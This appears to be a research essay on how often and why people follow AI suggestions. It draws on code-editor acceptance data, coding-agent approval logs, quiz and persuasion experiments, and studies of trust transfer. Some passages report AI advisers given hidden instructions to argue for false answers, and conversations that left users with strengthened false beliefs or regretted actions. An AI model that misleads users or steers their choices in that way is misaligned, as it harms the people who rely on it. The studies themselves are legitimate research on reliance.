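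The headline figure supports the claim that most people, after one conversation with a chatbot, say they did something it suggested. It doesn't show that people follow three suggestions in four, or that the chatbot changed what three people in four did. A trial could better estimate how many people change their behaviour because of a chatbot by applying the pension experiment's method to everyday life. For people who sleep badly, the chatbot could randomly suggest either a fixed bedtime or no coffee after noon, and the researchers could later ask everyone about both. If 50 per cent of those advised to fix their bedtime had done so, compared with 35 per cent of those advised about coffee, the difference of 15 percentage points would estimate the share of people whose behaviour the bedtime suggestion had changed. The estimate would still rely on what people report, but it would exclude those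 who would have fixed their bedtime anyway.

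## What usage records show about following AI

Companies that run AI tools can see some of what people do with a suggestion without asking them. A code editor can log whether a programmer inserted a suggestion and whether she then changed it. Other software logs whether a user let an AI agent run a command, stopped it halfway or overrode a warning. A chat service has the whole conversation, in which the user sometimes says what she did.

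These records cover far more people than most experiments, but they rarely show what someone would have done without the AI, and they often end before the person acts. In the case of the woman with the job offer, the company can see the drafted email and perhaps her reply that it's perfect, but not what she had already planned to ask for or whether she sent the email.

### Acceptance rates

Many code editors show an AI's suggestion as grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to insert it. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Programmers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about a third of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, according to *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025).

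The acceptance rate can change a lot even when the quality of the suggestions doesn't. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) varied how long their tool waited before showing a suggestion. Programmers accepted 4.9 per cent of suggestions with no delay, 15.4 per cent with a fixed delay, and 18.6 per cent when the delay adjusted to how often they had recently accepted suggestions. Only nine people used the tool enough to be included, and the three versions ran one after another, so some of the increase may come from people getting used to the tool.

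Even if the timing caused the whole increase, people may not have used more suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues report that the load on the AI model fell by 75 per cent. If the number of suggestions shown fell by as much, then 25 appeared where 100 had appeared before, and the numbers accepted were

100 × 0.049 ≈ 4.9 before, and 25 × 0.186 ≈ 4.7 after.

The acceptance rate would have almost quadrupled while the tool contributed slightly less. Software that hides the suggestions it predicts a programmer will reject raises the rate in the same way.

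*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a different main measure, the share of the code's characters that came from suggestions. This avoids the problem of how many suggestions to show, but it still doesn't show whose idea the code was. Suppose one programmer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions, 25 of which match what she was about to type. Another accepts only 10, but would have written something different each time. The first has the higher acceptance rate and saves more typing, but the suggestions changed what she wrote five times, compared with ten for the second.

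Hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions produces a similar figure, the override rate, which is the share of warnings that doctors dismiss. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings matter. A doctor who dismisses the other 90 has an override rate of 90 per cent, and so does a doctor who dismisses 90 at random, including about 9 of the 10 that matter. A warning also counts as dismissed if the doctor keeps the prescription but decides, because of the warning, to monitor the patient more closely.

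### Approving and interrupting an agent

Acceptance means something different when an AI agent carries out a task the user has set. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It estimates that users make about 70 per cent of decisions about what to do, while the agent makes about 80 per cent of decisions about how to do it. A user who keeps the agent's work is partly getting what she asked for and partly accepting choices she may never have considered.

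By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. Among people who have reached 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interruptions rise from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping.)

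These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, but someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent, so the extra interruptions may partly replace refusals. Interruptions also aren't always disagreements. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for them, 32 per cent were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

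Users make most of their objections after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7 per cent, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections.

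Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4 per cent of the code the agents wrote ended up in the versions that users saved to their projects. Users left out most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it, often after a complaint. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, 65.0 per cent of its output was kept, compared with 55.9 per cent in sessions where the user also wrote some of the saved code.

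The higher survival rate could mean that the agent did better work in those sessions or that users checked it less. There is some reason to suspect less checking, because an automatic scan found over three times as many new security flaws per saved line in this code as in code that users and agents wrote together. But the projects people hand over completely may differ from those they work on with an agent, and the programmers in this dataset are early adopters who may not be typical.

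Survival rates also leave out some kinds of influence. In a quarter of the sessions, the user wrote all the saved code. Some of these users may have asked the agent to explain a bug and then fixed it exactly as the agent suggested, but every line would be recorded as theirs.

### Why experienced users approve more

Automatic approval may be rising because people come to trust the agent as they use it. Anthropic suggests this explanation, pointing out that the rise is gradual. It also notes that the product requires manual approval by default, so some people may be changing a setting they never liked. If some of them take a long time to find the setting, automatic approval could rise gradually without any growth in trust.

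The agent also improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People with 750 sessions were, on average, using later versions than people who had just begun, so they may have approved more because the agent's work was better. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only explanation, because the agent's longest uninterrupted turns lengthened smoothly and didn't jump with each new model. This is weaker evidence about approvals, which are a different measure, and the software around the model was also changing all the time.

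People may also bring the agent different tasks as they gain experience. In Anthropic's later analysis, fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10 to 20 per cent. A user might watch every step when the agent repairs a working website but let it analyse a spreadsheet unsupervised. Harder tasks could also explain the extra interruptions. However, these figures describe all users in each month, so they don't show that the same people changed their tasks.

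Automatic approval could become more common without anyone changing, if cautious users leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit before their 750th session, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve automatically, and the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

The people who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users of the coding agent. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 took about five sessions a day. They probably differed from the average beginner from the start.

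Tracking the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would remove the effect of users leaving. Comparing beginners from different months would give an idea of how much changes to the product mattered, though only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of experience.

### Students with a quiz and a chatbot

In a field study of quizzes at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023, *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had records of both students' conversations with a chatbot and what the students did next. The chatbot, running GPT-4, replaced the usual student leaders for the first half-hour of some study sessions. Of the 216 students assigned to it, 182 used it on at least one question, producing 315 conversations. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each reply was correct and relevant to what the student had asked, and whether the student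 had followed it.

Students followed the chatbot in 52 per cent of conversations, but this average combines very different cases:

| The chatbot's reply | Conversations | Student followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Some of the irrelevant replies, such as a statement that the chatbot couldn't draw graphs, contained nothing to follow. Without the irrelevant replies, the rate is 60 per cent. Students followed correct replies slightly more often than wrong ones, but with only 56 wrong replies the difference could easily be due to chance.

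These are closer to agreement rates than to switch rates, because nobody recorded what students thought before they asked. Zheng and colleagues argue that someone still learning a subject may have no first answer to record.

The meaning of "following" can also be unclear when the advice is only part of a solution. Half of the students who followed a correct and relevant reply still got the question wrong. In the paper's example, the chatbot correctly tells a student to divide heat by temperature, but the student divides by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. The paper classifies this as following good advice and failing to apply it, but its note on the example says the student didn't follow the advice.

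In the study, 87 of the 182 students used the chatbot for one question and then stopped. They followed it in 39 of their 87 conversations (45 per cent), compared with 54 per cent of other students' conversations. This difference, too, could be due to chance. If it is real, the overall rate of following would rise as these students left, even if no individual student became more willing to follow the chatbot.

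### People who tell the chatbot what they did

Outside a quiz, a chat service usually has a record of what someone did only if she comes back and mentions it. *Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for such reports. It studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values.

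To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations in place of the researchers. A smaller Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger one rated the rest for their potential for each kind of harm, as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

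Severe potential was rare. Anthropic reports it in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. People typically asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives and accepted its wording with little or no change.

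The study then looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. An action counted only if the user said she had done something because of Claude and either regretted it or said it didn't reflect her own judgement. A plan to act wasn't enough. The model found such actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly 270. A belief counted if the user said that a false belief had become stronger, even if she hadn't acted on it, and the rate was 0.048 per cent. The study found no cases for value judgements.

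Neither figure measures how often people follow AI suggestions, because someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result isn't counted. For every conversation with a regretted action, there were nearly 50 with moderate or severe potential for such an action, and in most of those nobody knows what the user did. The 0.018 per cent figure therefore doesn't conflict with the British trial in which three in four people said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice.

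User ratings don't fill this gap. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and less often than usual when they had acted and regretted it. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, since a case counted only if the user was unhappy about what she had done or felt it wasn't her own choice. For false beliefs, where the definition didn't require regret, people still gave a thumbs-up more often than usual.

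## How a track record changes reliance on the same adviser

Experienced users let a coding agent act without approval more often than beginners do. To test whether experience with an adviser changes how much people rely on it, researchers can randomly assign people different histories with the adviser, then have it give everyone the same kind of advice. If the groups respond differently, the difference is due to their histories.

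A difference could still arise because people learn how accurate the adviser is, or because of path dependence in the narrower sense, where following advice itself makes people more willing to follow it again.

### Four conversations and a disagreement

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. In the first, 123 American students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then reconsidered five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had hidden instructions to argue for whichever answer the researchers had assigned.

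The first four conversations created the track record. The adviser argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. These conversations covered questions the student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. The fifth conversation covered a question the student had been unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer. The adviser was right in about half of these disagreements.

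After every conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the final disagreement, the adviser persuaded 95 per cent of the students it had always advised correctly, 80 per cent of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61 per cent of those it had always misled. The gap between 95 and 61 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the gaps between 80 per cent and the other two figures might be.

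Most people still followed the adviser after four errors in a row. But their average confidence in their first answer to the final question was only 21 per cent, so some would probably have changed it anyway. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence *c* switches by chance in (1 − *c*)/2 of cases, which gives about 40 per cent here. The experiment can't test this assumption because nobody answered twice without an adviser, but the comparison between the three groups doesn't depend on it.

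Students could tell that the bad adviser gave poor advice. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, their average answer was 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right. Landes and colleagues found a similar result with moral advice, where absurd suggestions reduced people's trust in an AI but not its influence on them.

### What happens without feedback

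The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The track record now made no difference. The adviser persuaded 90 per cent of students after four right answers, 88 per cent after a mixed record and 89 per cent after four wrong ones.

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 420 students got feedback. They also made the final disagreement harder for the adviser to win by having it argue for a wrong answer on the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). About half the students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons, instead of having a conversation.

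| Share persuaded in the final disagreement | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of after an adviser that had been right four times suggested a different one. Without feedback, the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance.

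Conversations were more persuasive than hints, but a good track record helped both. It multiplied the odds of persuasion by about eight for conversations (from 21:79 to 67:33) and by about five for hints, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that students mainly learned how reliable a source was and did not need to build rapport with it.

The experiments without feedback also happen to test whether following an adviser leads to more following. In the first four conversations, students resisted false claims more than true ones, probably because they knew something about the questions. In the third experiment, students followed the adviser that was always right in 81 per cent of these early disagreements, and the one that was always wrong in 48 per cent. But on the final question, the first group was no more likely than the second to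 follow its adviser (38 per cent, compared with 48). In the second experiment, the early rates were 83 and 53 per cent, and the final rates were 90 and 89 per cent.

If following made people more inclined to follow, the group that had followed more should still have been following more at the end. Hearing four weak arguments should also have made the other group warier, widening the gap. The test is imperfect because the researchers randomised what the adviser argued for, not whether students followed its advice. Only 97 students in the third experiment had conversations without feedback, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

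Oddly, students who had resisted several false claims didn't become more sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In earlier studies, including one by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people did adjust to an adviser's quality without feedback. However, those advisers gave numbers, which can be obviously absurd and so can reveal much more about an adviser's quality than a choice between two plausible answers.

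Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or unclear. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a career may wait years to see the result, and may never know how much the advice affected it.

### Where reliance starts

On the question students were unsure about, an adviser whose accuracy they couldn't check persuaded about 90 per cent of them, almost as many as an adviser that had been right four times (95 per cent). Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting AI and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes, rather than gradually gaining trust through use. This loss of trust fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found when people saw a forecasting model's errors.

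Learning that an adviser has been right can also increase reliance when reliance is not already high. In the third experiment's conversations, the adviser persuaded about 44 per cent of students who got no feedback. Feedback that it had always been right raised this to 67 per cent, and feedback that it had always been wrong lowered it by the same amount, to 21 per cent.

Repeated use without feedback had no such clear effect. In one group, the adviser's success rate rose from 65 to 100 per cent over the first four conversations. But the 100 per cent figure comes from only 18 disagreements, and the same group followed the adviser 38 per cent of the time on the final question.

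The fourth experiment tested whether a good record raises reliance above its starting level. The participants were American adults recruited online, the AI was OpenAI's GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. When GPT-5 disagreed with people in the first conversation, it persuaded 83 per cent of them. After four right answers, it persuaded 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

That comparison is uneven because GPT-5 argued for the truth in most of the first disagreements but only half of the final ones, and true claims were generally easier to defend. The researchers therefore also calculated a starting level from people for whom true and false claims had been equally likely. It was 74 per cent, which makes the rise to 90 per cent larger. After two right answers and two wrong ones, GPT-5 persuaded only 55 per cent. The researchers hadn't planned the 74 per cent comparison, and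 another way of adjusting for truth gave a weaker result. Still, the comparison suggests that good results can strengthen people's reliance and that the starting level was already high.

Some participants in the fourth experiment had a human adviser, another participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. These advisers persuaded 51 per cent of people after a perfect record and 45 per cent after a mixed one, which was not a detectable difference. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI. This makes it hard to explain the contrast between GPT-5 and the human advisers by what people believed about their adviser.

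A more likely reason is that the human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. People may have learned from the feedback that such an adviser was right, but concluded from the explanation that the adviser had been lucky.

Each of the four experiments consisted of five short conversations in one sitting, with no reward for correct answers. They can't show what happens over months of use, or when a mistake has consequences for the user.

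### Early errors and late errors

Two advisers can make the same number of mistakes at different times. If the timing matters, someone whose adviser did badly at first may still distrust it after it improves.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a name supposedly supplied by an image-recognition system. About half the participants had studied entomology at university, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Nineteen of the names were right. Half the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

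The novices trusted the system whichever order they saw, presumably because they couldn't spot the errors. The entomologists' average trust was much higher when the right names came first. When the wrong names came first, their trust stayed low, rising only slightly as the system improved. One noticed the improvement but wrote that "by then I distrusted the system".

Average trust can differ with the order of right and wrong answers even if first impressions don't last. If someone simply kept a running score of the system's accuracy, that score would average about 80 per cent across the eight points where people rated their trust if the right names came first, and 17 per cent if they came last, although both scores would end at 47.5 per cent. Judgements at the end are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 names. The entomologists' final estimates of the system's accuracy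 still depended on the order, which suggests a real order effect, but a trust questionnaire at the end showed no clear difference. Participants were never asked to act on the system's answers.

Two experiments with more trials give conflicting results. In both, people decided whether blue or orange squares covered more of each of 300 images, with recommendations from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy either rose in steps from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50.

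In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told 80 participants the right answer after every trial. Those who had started with the accurate aid reported more trust throughout, even at the end, when their aid was no better than chance and the other group's was perfect. This suggests that first impressions strongly affect trust, although the statistical test seems to treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent, which would overstate how certain the result is.

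In the other experiment, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*) gave no feedback and found no difference in trust between the two groups. But the switch rate followed the aid's accuracy, rising by roughly 10 percentage points over the session when the aid improved and falling by roughly 15 when it got worse.

People could have produced this pattern without learning anything about the aid. Suppose someone gets 70 per cent of the images right alone. She will be wrong in 30 per cent of her disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all of her disagreements with a perfect aid. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers, so they would switch more often when the aid is accurate, even if they did not know it had improved.

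### A model of how people keep score

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested several explanations of how people update their view of an automated aid's reliability. They analysed data from 240 students who classified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be correct. The aid's accuracy sometimes changed without warning. The students' estimates moved in the right direction, but lagged behind the true accuracy and depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong.

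One simple account of such learning is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate),

where the latest result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The version that generally fitted best runs this rule twice, with a slow learning rate of about 0.03 and a fast one of about 0.35. A person normally goes by the slow estimate, but uses the fast one when the two differ by more than about 0.3, a sign that the aid may have changed.

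Suppose someone initially expects the aid to be right 80 per cent of the time. After five right suggestions followed by five wrong ones, her slow estimate is 71 per cent and her fast estimate is 11 per cent. These are far apart, so she uses the fast estimate. If the five wrong suggestions come first, her slow estimate is 73 per cent and her fast estimate is 89 per cent, and she uses the slow one. The same ten results lead to very different opinions depending on their order, and the most recent results count most.

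According to this model, the effect doesn't last. If both histories continue with the same ten results, the estimates will usually end up within two percentage points of each other. This conflicts with the lasting first impressions that Holland and Neyedli report, perhaps partly because they asked about general trust, while Strickland and colleagues asked for a forecast of the next result. For some students, though, a model with no learning fitted best.

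### From one suggestion to the next

One error usually lowers trust more than one success raises it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each of 40 trials, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Trust rose by 1 to 2 points on average after a correct recommendation and fell by 4 to 5 after a wrong one. At those rates, about three correct recommendations make up for one wrong one.

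This experiment also gives a rough idea of whether following the adviser affects trust when its performance is the same. When people's first answer was right and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they had switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they had kept their own. When their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, trust rose by 1.9 points if they had switched and by 1.6 if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Following therefore had a clear effect only when it led to a mistake, in which case it lowered trust further. But people chose when to switch, so the trials where they switched may have differed from those where they didn't.

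People's trust in an AI after one problem also predicts whether they follow its advice on the next. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had 60 members of the public answer science questions and 20 doctors diagnose written cases, with advice from a simulated AI. Each person worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The higher the rating, the more often people switched to the AI's answer when they next disagreed with it (correlations between 0.80 and 0.95). Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

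These correlations don't show that trust caused the switching, let alone that following one suggestion caused people to follow the next. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's answers and calculated the switch rate at each level of trust. People who generally trust AI could account for most of the high ratings and most of the switches, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Averaging within each level also removes much of the variation between people, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for individual decisions.

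A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of a group follows 80 per cent of suggestions, the other half follows 20 per cent, and no decision affects any other. In the whole group, people follow half of all suggestions. The chance that a person follows two in a row is

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

After someone follows a suggestion, the chance that she follows the next one is 0.34/0.5, or 68 per cent. After someone rejects a suggestion, it is 32 per cent. As in Heckman's urn problem, following seems to more than double the chance of following again, although it doesn't change any individual's chance.

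*Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)* shows how such differences between people can distort real data. ("DGP" stands for "data-generating process".) Participants estimated a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. In 3,122 cases, the AI contradicted someone who was at least 90 per cent sure and who then barely changed their estimate. These participants probably thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. After such a case, people revised less on the next task, as if the mistake had put them off.

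But people who usually ignore the AI are also more likely to produce such cases. After adjustment for each person's usual behaviour and other differences between tasks, people were only 0.7 percentage points less likely to revise at all, a difference that could be due to chance. They also moved 0.7 points less towards the recommendation, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

Some problems remain even with separate baselines. A period of good performance by the AI can raise both trust and switching, and people's baselines can drift. *The Belief Update Gate (2026)* cites models in which hidden states produce the observed changes in reliance. A cleaner test of following itself would require a randomly chosen half of the participants to accept the early suggestions, while showing everyone the same results.

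### Learning from the advice itself

People can also learn about the subject from an adviser, and then agree with the adviser more often without relying on it more. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, tested this by examining the estimates people made before seeing any advice on a question.

In their first experiment, 189 students estimated 30 distances between European capitals. They answered the first ten questions alone. After that, some got advice from earlier participants and others did not. Nobody learned the true distances. On the later questions, first estimates by students who got no advice were off by an average of 70 per cent of the true distance. First estimates by those who got advice were off by about 47 per cent, although they had not yet seen any advice about the distance in question. After they saw the advice and revised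 their estimates, the error fell only slightly further, to 43 per cent.

Better first estimates accounted for about 83 per cent of the benefit of advice. In two further experiments, one of them about the weights of everyday objects, the share was between 76 and 94 per cent when the adviser was at least moderately good. This is probably because advice gives people a sense of scale. Someone whose guesses are always far above the adviser's can start guessing lower.

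The averages depend heavily on people who had been wildly wrong. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of students became more accurate after they began to get advice, compared with 55 per cent of those who never got any. In the third experiment, 84 per cent improved with the best adviser, and the worst adviser did no detectable harm.

In the third experiment, telling students how their adviser ranked made no significant difference to how much they learned, whereas feedback was decisive in the study by Jones and colleagues. This may be because the tasks differed. A series of good estimates shows a student which distances are plausible, even if she doesn't know how good the adviser is. But an AI's answer to a physics question may be little help with the next question, about probability.

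This kind of learning can make a growing agreement rate misleading. Suppose a woman guesses 2,800 kilometres for a distance that her adviser puts at 1,400. She gives the advice a weight of 0.4 and settles on 2,240, which is 840 away from the adviser's figure. Many questions later, she has a better sense of scale and guesses 1,500 for another distance that the adviser puts at 1,400. With the same weight, she settles on 1,460, which is only 60 away. Her answers are now much closer to the adviser's, but she relies on the advice no more than before.

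The weight of advice has the opposite problem. What she learned from earlier advice has already changed her first estimate, so the measure leaves it out.

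## Whether following one recommendation makes people follow others

The woman with the job offer takes the chatbot's suggestion and asks for more money. A month later, her bank's app suggests moving her savings to another account. If following the chatbot's suggestion makes her more likely to follow the app's, then each suggestion people accept could make the next one easier to accept, whatever its source.

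A person who follows one chatbot recommendation might follow others because she now sees herself as someone who takes advice and wants to act consistently. She might also have formed a habit of accepting suggestions without much thought, or the chatbot's good advice could have convinced her that software generally gives good advice.

These explanations make different predictions. Consistency should matter most if she freely chose to follow the chatbot, and it should still affect her if she never learns how the advice turned out. A habit should take many repetitions in a similar setting to form. Trust depends on results, so if the chatbot's suggestion went badly, she should be less willing to follow the app.

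### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have studied consistency mostly with requests. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser asked householders in Palo Alto, California, for a small favour, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, unattractive billboard reading "Drive Carefully" in their front garden. Of those first asked to display the little sign, 76 per cent agreed to the billboard, compared with 17 per cent of people who had not had the earlier request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

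Other householders first got a request to sign a petition, or a request about keeping California beautiful. Just under half of them later agreed to the billboard. The effect was weaker but still extended to a new requester, task and cause. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the research up to then and found that, even under the best conditions, the average correlation between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, a correlation of that size means about 58 per cent agree after a small request and 42 per cent without one. The results of the experiment with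 the little sign and the billboard correspond to a correlation of about 0.6.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. Making a small request first increased agreement to a larger one in Ukraine in 2003, but not in Poland that year or in either country in 2013.

The effect can persist when a different person makes the second request. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the large request came from the same person or a new one, and whether it came immediately or two days later. People who had agreed to a small request were more likely than a control group to agree to the large one in every condition except when the same person asked immediately.

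*Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) reports that researchers disagree about why such techniques work. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) concludes that several processes contribute, including changes in self-image, a wish to be consistent, and resistance to feeling pushed, though this resistance would make people less likely to agree.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-concept clarity and the foot-in-the-door procedure*, found some evidence for the role of self-image. They asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless, and a few days later asked them to help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to help if they had a clear sense of themselves, but less likely to help if their sense of themselves was less clear. An average effect can therefore be small because larger effects in opposite directions partly cancel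 out.

Even a large foot-in-the-door effect would be little evidence that following one piece of advice makes people follow others. Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only for prosocial requests, meaning those that help other people or a good cause, such as a request to put up a sign. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about her own salary or savings is looking after herself, so she has no obvious reason to see herself as helpful. In Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, students who had followed more of an adviser's early suggestions were no more likely to follow the same adviser's last one.

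### Habits and their cues

In psychology, a habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers without much thought. Habits usually take weeks to form. In *How are habits formed* (2010), Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple behaviour every day in the same situation, such as eating fruit with lunch. The behaviour took a median of 66 days to become almost as automatic as it would get, with a range of 18 to 254 days across people.

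An hour-long experiment therefore can't rule out a habit of following. Habits depend on their cues, though, so there is little reason to expect such a habit to spread far. A programmer who presses Tab whenever grey text appears might do the same in another code editor, but it is less clear why this would make her more likely to accept a doctor's suggestion.

### When one aid fails

Most studies of whether trust spreads from one adviser to another start with a failure. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 people in the United States and India to imagine a flight on which the automatic oxygen masks had failed. Participants then trusted four other devices on the aircraft less, as well as the pilots, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive.

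Emotion accounted for some of this loss of trust, but the loss could also be reasonable. Broken oxygen masks are evidence that the airline maintains its aircraft badly, and the participants knew nothing else about the other devices. They only rated their trust in an imaginary situation, so the study doesn't show whether they would have stopped relying on any of the devices.

Experienced operators who could watch each machine for themselves responded differently. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 fighter pilots flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, supervising four drones at a time and choosing one for a strike. In four of the missions, one drone made errors, but this did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable drones. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could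 easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons warned that others need to replicate it. Still, distrust may spread less when people have direct evidence about each machine.

People's distrust of one AI system can also spread to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes two experiments that found this. In one, by Richardson and colleagues, an algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In the other, by Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, while people who saw a human behave harmfully generalised less to other humans.

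Experience with an AI on one task can change how much people use it on another. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people could let an AI make predictions for them in two unrelated tasks. When the AI made systematic errors in one task, people used it less often in the other as well, even though its predictions there were still the best possible.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, found something similar with a writing assistant. Participants wrote one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish, where the researchers expected the AI to perform worse. Those who began in Spanish later used the assistant less in English. There was also moderate evidence that those who began in English later used it more in Spanish. Tiredness can't explain both results, because it would reduce use in the second task whichever language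 came first.

The increase in Spanish is one of the few signs that a good experience with an adviser makes people rely more on other advisers, or on the same adviser elsewhere. Most of these studies show that a failure reduces this reliance. A success may not have an equal and opposite effect, especially since errors usually change trust in a single adviser more than successes do.

### The same AI on three tasks

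In a 2026 experiment, Biswas and colleagues tested whether good and bad experiences with an AI carry over between tasks. They asked 240 American adults to find grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order, with ten problems per task. For each problem, participants either answered it themselves or let the AI answer. The AI correctly answered 30 per cent of the grammar problems, 60 per cent of the trip problems and 90 per cent of the picture problems. After each problem, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had answered themselves, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

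People who gave a higher estimate of the AI's accuracy at the end of one task also gave a higher estimate at the start of the next, by about 3 percentage points for every 10. People with higher estimates let the AI answer more often.

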